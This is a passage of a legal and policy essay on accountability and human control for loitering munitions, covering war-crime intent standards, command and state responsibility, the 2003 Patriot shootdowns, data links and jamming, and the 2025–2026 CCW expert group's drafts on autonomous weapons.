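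That leaves errors that careful people could not have foreseen. Such errors already happen in war, as when a shell with a hidden flaw falls short, and few people think one such death makes a whole war unjust. So the first step of the argument seems too strong. Sparrow could reply that a faulty shell is a rare accident, while a searching munition can kill the wrong people when working normally. That is a fair point against a force that launches thousands of them, but such a force will soon learn how often they go wrong and can then no longer call the errors unforeseeable.

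### Intent and recklessness

A person can be morally responsible for a risk without being guilty of a war crime, and the gap in accountability is wider for war crimes. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Under article 30, a person is normally guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".

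The word "will" excludes most risks, so it is not enough that the accused foresaw possible harm and accepted it, a state of mind lawyers call *dolus eventualis*. According to Justice in Conflict, the ICC confirmed this strict reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.

The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower standard when, in 2003, it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" if this causes death or serious injury, and the tribunal held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence.

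Its judges could also infer intent from the choice of weapon. In 2007, they convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over rocket attacks on Zagreb in 1995. They found that the rockets, which scattered submunitions, could not hit specific targets from the range at which Martić's forces fired them, and concluded that he had wilfully made civilians the object of attack. A court could apply the same reasoning to a commander who sends a munition with a very unreliable seeker into a city.

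In the earlier example of a two-hour search along a road, the munition had a 22% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle by mistake in light traffic and a 91% chance in heavy traffic. The table shows roughly how the crew's knowledge would affect the outcome if the munition hit a bus and killed the passengers.

| What the crew knew at launch | Rome Statute: attacking civilians | Recklessness, as in Galić | Negligence in domestic law |
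| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They wanted it to hit civilians | Guilty | Guilty | A more serious charge would fit |
| They knew of the 91% chance | Arguable | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| They knew of the 22% chance and accepted it | Probably not guilty | Arguable | Guilty if a careful crew would not have launched |
| They had not read the test results | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty if reading them was part of their job |
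| No reasonable test would have revealed the fault | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

A commander who orders many launches can know that civilians will die without knowing in which attack. If each of 50 launches has a 22% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, about 11 will probably do so, and the chance that none does is less than 1 in 100,000. Such awareness might count as knowledge under article 30. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the commander had directed the attacks against civilians, and the commander could say that every launch was aimed at tanks.

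The legal scholar Marta Bo examined whether lowering the standard for *mens rea*, the state of mind that a crime requires, would close the gap. Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) deals with indiscriminate attacks in which people use semi-autonomous weapons or rely on artificial intelligence to choose targets. According to *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary from the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, Bo found that even *dolus eventualis* would often be missing, because working with such systems changes what people are aware of.

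This is plausible, since nobody can accept a risk that never occurs to them. An operator who sees a box labelled "tank" around a shape on the screen may not consider that it could be a bus. The crew of an unlinked munition do not see the shape, so a prosecutor would need to show what they knew about the munition's errors in general. A candid weapons review would help, because it would give the commander a written error rate. Unfortunately, commanders in a force that tests less know less and so bear less guilt, unless the law punishes them for failing to find out.

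*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) disputes the idea that "there will always be gaps in accountability for mistakes in war". Bo was replying to the law professor Kevin Jon Heller, who had argued in favour of using autonomous weapons.

Still, the accountability gap for honest mistakes is older than autonomous weapons and does not depend on the lack of a data link. In October 2015, the crew of a US gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew could see the building and could have stopped at any moment. US Central Command found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but that this was not a war crime because they had not known they were attacking a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments and none faced criminal charges.

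### Failing to stop a munition

A data link also makes it possible to accuse an operator of failing to stop an attack. Bo has asked whether it is a war crime to let an autonomous weapon continue an unlawful attack. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead targets a bus full of civilians. An operator who watches this on a screen and does nothing seems just as blameworthy as one who aimed at the bus.

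It may be hard to convict that operator at the ICC. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) explains that people can apparently commit a crime by failing to act only if the crime requires a particular result. The crimes of unlawful attack in Additional Protocol I require death or serious injury. The parallel crimes in the Rome Statute punish conduct, such as launching a disproportionate attack, whether or not anyone dies. A prosecutor would therefore have a better chance in a national court that applies the Protocol's version.

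Even if a munition has no link to its operator, a court can judge the decisions to launch it and to draw its search area across a town by what people knew at the time. The Asser Institute therefore goes too far in saying that if humans cannot control such a weapon, no one can be held accountable for its attack. But without a link, an operator who launched the munition lawfully cannot be guilty of failing to stop it when, for example, a bus enters its path.

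### Commanders and their subordinates

Military commanders can be guilty of crimes that they did not order. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander is responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, but the rule covers only crimes committed by people, so it does not apply to a munition as it would to a disobedient soldier.

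Command responsibility does not extend to munitions, because it concerns people. It makes a commander responsible for a subordinate's crime, and a crime requires a guilty mind. Rethinking SLIC, a legal website, points out that a robot cannot form intent, so there may be no underlying crime for the commander to answer for. A commander also cannot discipline a munition afterwards.

The munition's crew, however, are subordinates. Suppose a crew repeatedly launches searching munitions into a market to hit civilians, and their commander reads the reports and does nothing. The crew have committed a crime, and the commander can be convicted under article 28 whether or not the munitions had data links. But if the crew honestly believed that the market was a tank park, they probably committed no war crime. In that case the commander cannot be guilty under article 28 either, because the rule requires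 a crime by subordinates.

A commander can also be directly guilty for their own decisions, such as ordering a launch into a crowded city while knowing what the seeker will do there.

### State responsibility and "war torts"

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, and nobody has to prove what a particular soldier was thinking. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation, where appropriate, if it breaks the Protocol's rules. If a state's forces launched a munition without making feasible checks on the road, the state broke the rule on precautions, whether the fault lay with the designer, the reviewer or the crew.

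This answers much of the worry about blame passing between many people, because they all work for the same state or sell to it. It does not help the victims of a lawful attack. If the crew took every feasible precaution and the munition still hit a bus, the state may not have broken the law and so may have no duty to pay. Victims also have few ways to enforce a claim, since courts in one country usually refuse to hear cases about another country's military operations. Payment often depends on politics. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay US$61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, without admitting legal liability.

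Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed a remedy based on tort law, under which people can owe compensation for harm they cause even if they committed no crime. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of armed conflict even if no person acted wilfully. Her 2022 article *War Torts* extended the proposal to any harm to civilians in armed conflict, including harm from lawful attacks.

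The second version would cover the bus that was hit despite every precaution. It would also give armies a financial reason to prefer munitions that make fewer mistakes, with or without a link. But states would have to agree to it, and those that expect to do the most bombing would expect to pay the most. A rich state might also treat the payments as a routine expense. And money would not satisfy someone who, like Sparrow, thinks that a person should answer for a wrongful death.

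States can prosecute individuals for negligence in cases the Rome Statute does not cover. The Taiwanese crew went to prison although no one suggested they had meant to kill the fisherman. Many armed forces can also punish soldiers for neglecting their duties. But these are national laws, and each state decides whether to prosecute its own soldiers. Taiwan had strong reasons to prosecute, since the dead man was a citizen and the accident was impossible to hide. A government at war will probably be less willing to try its own crew for killing people on the enemy's side.

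Designers are often harder to hold legally responsible than soldiers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a marine who drowned after a helicopter crash, the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain claims over faulty design. They are protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that tells the Pentagon how often its seeker misidentifies lorries as tanks may be safe from such claims, but the warning would at least show that officials knew about the problem when they bought the munition.

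### Lost records

All these rules depend on someone finding out what happened. A data link lets the control station record what the operator saw and ordered. Without one, the attacking force may have no record of what the munition detected, and may not know that it hit a bus.

Suppose investigators find a burnt bus and fragments of a searching munition. The crew may have drawn the search area across a road they knew was full of civilians. The software may have mistaken the bus for a military vehicle. Jamming may have disrupted the munition's navigation, so that it drifted out of its search area. The first explanation points to the crew and their commander, while the other two point mainly to the designer and the reviewer. The fragments look the same in each case. In a criminal trial, that doubt would protect everyone, since the prosecution has to prove its case against each person separately.

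A record of the settings entered before launch would help investigators a great deal. If it includes the search area, time limit, target types and software version, they can check whether the bus was inside the area and run the same software on pictures of similar buses. The force can store this record before launch, without a data link, and can send a second drone to film the result, as it might after an artillery strike.

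Forces do not always keep even simple records. In the Taiwanese case, the Control Yuan found that the crew had not logged the removal of the missile plugs from the armoury, and that the squadron had destroyed a year of exercise applications it should have filed. After the launch, the supervisor copied down the coordinates and restarted the console in training mode. The investigators could still question everyone involved and examine the ship. After a strike in war, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya, the attacking side would hold any such evidence and might have reasons to keep it secret.

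A state that cannot obtain direct proof may be able to rely on circumstantial evidence in an international court. In 1946, mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid them. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that an injured state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state's control of the territory makes direct proof difficult. It found that Albania must have known about the mines and was responsible for failing to warn the ships. The same reasoning could help a state whose civilians were killed by a munition whose settings only the attacker knows, although the ruling concerned control of territory rather than control of data. The court ordered Albania to pay compensation in 1949, and the two countries settled the debt in the 1990s.

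## Whether human control requires a live link

Many campaigners think that people control an attack only while somebody can still change it. They therefore do not accept that a crew controlled an attack through the settings they entered before launch, even if a court can judge the crew by those settings.

Control in advance means setting limits before launch on which types of target the munition may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Control in real time takes place during the flight and includes watching the video, approving a target or aborting the dive.

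IAI, which makes the Harpy, also sells the Harop, a similar munition with a camera and a two-way data link. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a study of 24 models, a Harop operator chooses the area where the munition circles, can redirect it in flight, inspects the target on video before authorising the strike, and can abort if the scene changes. The Harpy has no link, so its crew cannot influence the attack after launch. Bode and Watts could not verify how crews use either munition in practice, and they relied partly on the manufacturer's advertising.

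### In, on and out of the loop

A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each target before the weapon attacks, and "on the loop" if the weapon attacks by itself unless they stop it. People are "out of the loop" if nobody can step in once the weapon is active. The loop is the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, an idea borrowed from control engineering.

Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the US category of semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. The match is loose because the loop terms describe control in real time, while the US categories also cover choices made before launch. A Javelin is semi-autonomous because the gunner chose the tank, yet the gunner is out of the loop for the whole flight. The crew of an unlinked Harpy is also out of the loop, but never chose a particular radar. The loop terms are therefore a poor guide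 to munitions without a link.

### Meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment

*Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, published in April 2013, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. Its publisher, Article 36, is a British organisation named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews. Article 36 wanted people to control each attack, and listed three requirements. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

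A Javelin gunner can meet all three requirements without a link. But Article 36 also wrote that setting a mission's parameters is "clearly not sufficient", and that control stops being meaningful when one weapon makes several attacks that each need timely thought. That would exclude a munition that searches a district for hours and strikes repeatedly, but it might not exclude a sensor-fuzed shell. Article 36 acknowledged the argument that operators use such shells lawfully by controlling where and for how long the sensors work.

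Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats, started from the premises that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding why, is not really in control. They also added a requirement missing from the 2013 list, "a potential for timely intervention". This comes closest to requiring a data link, although "timely" could also mean shortly before launch.

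People who use the phrase "meaningful human control" often don't say what humans should control. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* points out that it could be the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. An army that can withdraw a faulty munition from service controls the weapon system in one sense, but withdrawing it doesn't protect people from a munition already in flight.

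The US standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 that the 2023 version kept unchanged. Scharre calls it a centrepiece of the US position in talks at the United Nations. The standard allows people to exercise that judgment entirely before launch and does not require them to control the weapon constantly.

The directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. A munition without a link could meet this requirement only by shutting itself down, unless "systems" means the whole type of munition, which the military could stop using.

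Britain has also pointed to control that people exercise in advance. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister told Parliament in June 2013 that weapons would always be under human control. The minister acknowledged that a few defensive systems could operate automatically, but said a person was always involved in setting their parameters.

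### The argument for a live link

The case for a link runs as follows:

1. People control an attack only if they can respond to new facts that bear on whether it should go ahead.
2. Such facts can arise after launch.
3. Once a munition is in flight, people can respond to new facts only through a data link.
4. So people do not control an attack by a munition without a link.

The third step is nearly true. A munition's own sensors can make it break off an attack, but only in response to changes that the crew thought of and the sensors can detect. A seeker would not detect, for example, a ceasefire that began during the flight.

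The first step is the weak one, because it doesn't say how many new facts people must be able to respond to. If they must be able to respond to every fact until impact, then even a rifle bullet is not under human control. If they only need to be able to respond to most of the changes that are likely to matter, the argument applies to a munition that searches a road for two hours, but hardly to a missile that flies for 20 seconds. The second version is more plausible, and under it the need for a link depends on how long the munition flies and where it is used.

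Another reason for wanting a person in the loop is that, as Bode and Watts write, a human can show mercy or restraint, and a weapon that strikes whenever its sensors match a target profile removes that possibility. An operator might see a frightened conscript on the video and decide not to attack, even though the law would allow it. This argument is strongest for munitions that attack people and much weaker for a munition that homes on an unattended radar. It also supports having a person choose the target more clearly than it supports keeping a link until impact, since a gunner can show mercy by not firing.

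### Tight limits and unreliable links

The best reply is that tight limits on a munition can leave people with little to respond to. The Dutch peace organisation PAX, in *Increasing Complexity* (2023), gives three reasons why older automated defences leave their users in control. Users know roughly where the weapon will apply force, they are present to notice changes and switch it off, and it attacks only simple targets, such as incoming missiles and shells. Nobody is present where an unlinked munition strikes, but a crew can still limit it to a small area and a simple type of target.

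The earlier example of a two-hour search along a road shows how much limits can achieve. With a 2% error rate and about 12 passing civilian vehicles, the munition had a 22% chance of attacking one. Suppose a supervisor with a link catches half of the mistakes. The error rate per vehicle falls to 1%, and the chance becomes:

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

A ten-minute search without a supervisor would examine about one civilian vehicle, so the chance of a mistake would be about 2%. The supervisor would have to catch 11 out of every 12 mistakes to make the two-hour search equally safe. The short search is also less likely to find a tank, so a commander might refuse the ten-minute limit.

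Links are also unreliable. An enemy can jam them, as both armies do in Ukraine, or try to take them over. The US directive requires designers to allow for "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". How much harm an intruder could do depends on which commands the munition accepts. An intruder who can only order it to abort can waste it, but one who can give it new targets might send it into a town.

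The unreliability of data links weakens the case for depending on one, but an unreliable link may still be the only way for people to control a munition. Only the argument from tight limits directly addresses the case for a link, by showing that operators would have little need to intervene in some attacks.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) take a position between the two sides. They criticise a Dutch approach because it could leave a weapon without human restraint after deployment, which they find especially troubling where civilians are present. But they also reject a single strict rule for every weapon, and think milder control may be enough for certain defences against rockets and missiles and for weapons in very limited environments.

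### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A link may also connect the weapon to an operator who approves whatever targets it selects. The best-known evidence comes from the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, and on 2 April two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F-18. Three aircrew died. Between these incidents, another battery locked its radar on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery.

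*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, describes the crew's role in two of the Patriot's modes. In semi-automatic mode, the crew are "in the loop" and make the critical decisions. In automatic mode, they are "on the loop", and the system can fire unless they stop it. They may have only seconds to do so.

The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile diving on the battery. Its criteria were based on the many such missiles found worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The jet also did not answer the battery's electronic friend-or-foe query. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training.

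Bode and Watts say that the Americans used the Patriot in automatic mode during the war, but the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss reported that the crew launched the missile. If the inquiry is right, a person made the final decision and got it wrong. The crew could have refused to fire, but they saw the aircraft as a symbol that the software had already labelled, and they had little independent information to challenge the label.

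John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with long experience of the Patriot, blamed the job as well as the software. People who only monitor a machine have too little to do while it works, so their attention drifts, and then they must take over at the hardest moment. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences of this kind use lethal force. According to Hawley, the army could meet this requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

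The shootdowns made up 2 of the Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%. Eleven engagements are too few to reliably predict how often the system would make such mistakes in another war. Bode and Watts examined four air-defence systems because each had shot down an aircraft by mistake. These cases show how supervision fails, but not how often supervisors have stopped a wrong shot, since there is then no crash to investigate.

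The Patriot is also an imperfect comparison for a loitering munition. A Harop operator can see a vehicle on video and may be able to wait, while a Patriot crew had a minute to judge a symbol on a screen. The evidence is therefore strongest against links that carry only the software's conclusions or leave no time to question them.

After the shootdowns, Patriot crews needed specific permission from the air force before firing. This added a second human judgment, but Hawley wrote that it "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to wait for permission. War on the Rocks, a defence website, similarly says that ships' self-defence systems may work less well if they have to wait for a person.

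Bode and Watts still see a use for supervision. They want operators to understand the situation, how the weapon chooses targets and where it tends to fail, and to be able to question its choices and abort. In their study of loitering munitions, they recommend that people assess each target in real time and also limit the area and duration of the search. The evidence supports combining these two kinds of control better than it supports using either alone, although no crew can apply both fully to a munition without a link.

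### A link cut two seconds or two hours before impact

If the link fails two seconds before a munition hits a radar truck that the operator marked on video, few people would say the operator has lost control of the attack in any way that matters. Links in Ukraine can lag by two or three seconds, so an order sent at that moment might arrive too late anyway.

If the link fails two hours before impact, far more can change. Suppose that civilian vehicles stop beside the truck at random times, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one stops there during the time without a link is:

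- two seconds: 1 − e^(−2/7200) ≈ 0.03%
- two hours: 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

These figures include only arrivals, and a vehicle that stopped there might leave before the strike. But they explain why the two cases feel so different. The two-second case is a problem for the view that control always requires a link until impact, and the two-hour case is a problem for the view that approval at launch is always enough.

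Both views can explain the difference if they are stated more carefully. A supporter of links can say that over two hours the operator lost the chance to respond to many more changes, while a supporter of control in advance can say that two hours was too long a limit for that road. They would also agree about an unlinked munition flying for two hours towards a bunker on an empty island, where very little is likely to change.

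The two views still differ on unforeseen events. The crew may have had good reason to expect an empty island, but a fishing boat in trouble might land there an hour after they fired. Advance control can explain why the crew are not to blame, but requiring a link better explains the feeling that their control was incomplete, since they would have stopped the attack if they could.

### One person watching twenty munitions

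Suppose all the links work and one operator supervises twenty munitions. Each munition sends a proposed target every ten minutes on average, so the operator receives 120 an hour. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, checking them all takes 40 minutes of each hour, which looks manageable.

But targets often appear together, as when a column of lorries comes into view and six munitions propose targets at once. If the operator is on the loop and each munition dives after 30 seconds unless stopped, the operator can finish checking only one proposal, and the other five munitions dive without a proper check. If the operator is in the loop, those five wait for approval, and the last one gets its answer after two minutes. Some lorries may escape during the wait, but none is attacked without a check.

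An overworked operator will miss targets if every strike needs approval, and will let unchecked strikes through if strikes go ahead unless vetoed. Even the approval rule fails if the operator starts pressing "yes" to clear the queue. This is tempting when the software is good, because if 98 of every 100 proposals are right, an operator who approves everything will be right 98 times and will rarely see any benefit from checking.

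Bode and Watts cite a claim by the Polish manufacturer WB Group that one operator can "effectively control" up to ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack, and they warn that this could overload the operator. The claim is weak evidence that one person can properly judge ten targets, because it appears to rest on the company's own statement to a defence magazine, and because flying ten munitions to a target is a different task from deciding whether ten objects are lawful targets.

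This case is hard to explain if control just means having a working link, because the operator can stop any one of the twenty munitions, yet most people would say they barely control the group. Control in advance explains this more easily, since a small search area or a limit on simultaneous attacks would do more to prevent a mistake than another screen. But the argument for a link can explain why twenty munitions with an overworked supervisor still seem better than twenty with none, since the supervisor might notice a bus and stop at least one strike.

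### A link jammed in flight

A third munition loses its link halfway to the target. Whoever designed it or entered its settings has already decided what it will do.

| Behaviour after losing the link | What a person has decided | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abort | That no attack will happen without contact | The munition has to come down somewhere, perhaps with a live warhead |
| Continue to the chosen target | Which object to attack | The surroundings may have changed since the last picture |
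| Search for a target | A type of target and perhaps an area | The munition may choose an object that nobody has checked |

The three cases seem very different, although jamming cuts the link in all of them. A munition that continues to a chosen truck resembles an ordinary fire-and-forget missile. If it starts searching instead, its software makes a choice that the operator expected to make. Control in advance explains this difference well, because people have settled much more about the attack when the munition continues to the truck than when it searches. If control depended only on a live link, people would have equally little control in all three cases once the jamming started.

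The case for a link helps explain the appeal of aborting, which lets a person decide again with a new munition and fresh information. But an enemy who knew that the munition aborts when it loses its link could protect every headquarters with a cheap jammer, and soldiers waiting for the strike might die because it never came. The US directive does not demand the lowest possible risk. In the text that Scharre annotated, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, and the text no longer includes the 2012 rule against selecting new targets after losing contact.

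People face the same choice when they lose contact with their superiors. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. By the Revolutionary Guards' account, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and asked for permission to fire, but could not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic. The operator had about ten seconds to decide and fired anyway, as Bode and Watts recount. A rule against firing without permission would have saved the airliner if the operator had obeyed it, but it would also have let a real cruise missile through.

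A munition that loses its link can be more dangerous than one that never had a link. A crew who expect to supervise the whole flight may draw a search area of 50 square kilometres because they plan to check each target on video. If jamming cuts the video and the munition keeps searching, nobody is making the checks that justified such a large area. A crew who knew they would have no link might have drawn two square kilometres. A linked munition therefore needs a second, tighter set of limits that applies when contact fails.

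In one possible design, the operator's permission expires a set time after the munition loses contact, and the munition aborts if it has not yet struck the chosen target. On the road where a vehicle stops beside the target once every two hours on average, a limit of 72 seconds would keep the chance of a new arrival at about 1%. In a busy market the permission might have to expire within a second or two, and in open desert it could last much longer. The operator would have to set the limit before launch by estimating how quickly conditions around the target could change.

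## Proposed treaty rules and the Geneva talks

No treaty requires states to make a drone's permission to attack expire when the drone loses contact with its operator. For more than ten years, states have discussed rules for such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties meet in Geneva and add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they agree to restrict. A protocol binds only the states that join it. The parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a proposal.

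The Geneva talks are about autonomous weapons, so the lack of a data link matters there only if the munition also selects its own target. The proposals differ on whether a person must be able to stop such a munition in flight or whether limits set before launch are enough.

### The ICRC's proposed bans and limits

In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and all autonomous weapons that target people. It recommended that states limit the others' targets, how long and over what area they operate, and the situations in which forces may use them, for instance by allowing them only where there are no civilians. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to step in and deactivate them in time.

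The ICRC's two proposed bans would apply with or without a data link. A drone that picks out people by itself and dives on them would be illegal even if an operator were watching and could call it off. A crew without a link could respect the limits on targets, time, area and situations through the settings it enters before launch. The supervision requirement is harder to meet, because nobody can supervise a Harpy in flight. Read literally, the requirement would rule out every munition that selects its own target and has no link. But the ICRC recommended a combination of measures, so one could argue that a very small area and a very short search could make up for the lack of supervision.

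The ICRC's latest proposals focus on targets and would not require a data link to the operator. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to the text then under discussion. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The other would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

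The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could end up using such weapons. The first concern is especially strong for a munition without a link, since a soldier may surrender after launch, when nobody can call the munition back. The proposed ban depends on what triggers the strike, so it would not cover an anti-ship missile that homes on a warship's echo, even though the missile could kill two hundred sailors.

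The limit on objects addresses a different danger, that a target may stop being a military objective before the strike. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians. A tank is much less likely to change status like this. The limit would be a military disadvantage in a war like Ukraine's, where soldiers on both sides often drive civilian vehicles. A munition could not select and attack such a vehicle by itself, though a person still could.

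### The expert group's wording on deactivation

From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a "set of elements" for a possible agreement. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked states whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. This question bears on whether the law requires a data link to the operator.

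Under the 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the word "or", a munition without a data link could meet this provision by destroying or disarming itself, as a sensor-fuzed submunition does if it finds no vehicle.

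The December draft relied mainly on limits that people set in advance. The people responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon should stay within "a defined perimeter" and not significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

Self-destruction solves a narrower problem than an abort command. It can stop a munition that has found no target from flying on or lying armed in a field. It does not protect a bus that stops beside a radar truck, because the munition is working as intended when it hits both.

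UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists three more drafts, from June, July and early September, and then the final report. The group adopted it at the end of its last session, in the first days of September. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the final report as saying that states should make it possible to deactivate or neutralise the weapons as far as feasible, operate them under a responsible human chain of command, and set appropriate limits on the scale of the operation, the types of target, the duration and the area.

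"As far as feasible" is weaker than the December wording, and its meaning for a munition without a link is uncertain. Operators cannot feasibly deactivate a Harpy after launch, but IAI sells the similar Harop with a two-way link, so including a link was evidently feasible. The provision would require little of Harpy's users if "feasible" refers only to the weapon as it exists, but if it also refers to design choices, a state would need a reason, such as heavy jamming, for buying the version without a link.

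Turkey, whose company STM makes the Kargu-2, recorded its interpretation shortly before the group adopted the report. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon could perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised earlier. This interpretation does not bind other states, but it fits the wording, since neither the December draft nor the final report, as summarised, requires a data link.

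The last drafts also dropped several provisions, including a paragraph in the December version against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained on 3 September that some delegations had rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

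At that point the draft still included requirements on how predictable and reliable the weapons must be. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported that the final version dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design and development. It blamed the cuts on states including Russia and the United States. The cuts matter most for munitions without a data link, because no operator can correct them if they behave unexpectedly. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, disliked the cuts but still considered the final text a sufficient basis for negotiating one.

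### Five weapons under the proposed rules

The September text covers lethal weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. 日本時事新聞 reports that it excludes attacks in which the people who plan or carry them out decide on the specific target and the timing. The chair explained before adoption that the target may also be a "specific group of targets", such as an identified formation. If people choose only a class of targets and the weapon selects objects within it, the text covers the weapon.

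If a weapon is covered, the recommended limits and safeguards apply to it in addition to the existing law of armed conflict, but coverage alone does not make the weapon illegal. The table applies the September text and the ICRC's proposals to five munitions.

| Munition and use | Does the September text cover it? | Could it follow the text's measures without a link? | Effect of the ICRC's proposals |
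| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Javelin locked on to a tank before launch | No: the gunner chooses the tank and the moment | The measures do not apply | None |
| Anti-ship missile searching for a selected ship | Open: the crew choose a ship, but the seeker can accept another | If covered, yes, with a small search area away from other ships | Open whether it counts as autonomous; if so, warships are permitted targets but nobody can supervise the missile |
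| Harpy searching for any hostile radar | Yes: the crew choose only a class of signals | Probably, with limits on area and time; open what "feasible" deactivation means | Military radars are permitted targets; open whether tight limits could replace supervision |
| Drone that flies only the last stretch alone | No, if it can only follow what the pilot marked; open if it can also find another target | The measures do not apply in the first case | None in the first case, even if the pilot marks a soldier |
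| V2U as Ukraine describes it | Yes: it searches for and selects targets | Open: nobody outside Russia knows its limits on area, time and targets | Illegal if it targets people or its effects are unpredictable; otherwise only objects that are military by nature |

Anti-ship missiles are hard to classify because the September text combines two tests. The chair said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation, and that a weapon's purpose or main function does not matter. A seeker that homes on the largest echo is capable of attacking a ship nobody chose, as happened when a Harpoon hit the freighter Jagvivek. But the exception depends on what people decided in a particular attack, and the pilot who fired that Harpoon had chosen a target hulk.

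The text could therefore be read to cover the missile because of its capabilities, or to exclude it because of the pilot's choice. The second reading seems better. The exception would be pointless if it never applied to weapons that can select a target, since weapons that cannot do so need no exception. The chair told delegations to read the sentences together and consistently, which supports giving both some effect but does not settle the case.

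The reference to timing raises another problem. An anti-ship missile arrives within minutes, so the crew firing it choose both the ship and, roughly, the time of the strike. Suppose a crew send a Harpy against a specific radar that is switched off, and the Harpy circles for three hours until the radar transmits. The crew chose the target, but the time of the strike depended on when the radar's operators switched it on. If both conditions must be met, the September text would cover the Harpy even in this use.

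Last-stretch guidance is the easiest modern case if the software only follows an object in the camera image. The case becomes harder if an update lets the drone search for another vehicle after losing the first. The pilot may not want that function, but by the chair's explanation, the drone's capabilities count more than anyone's intent.

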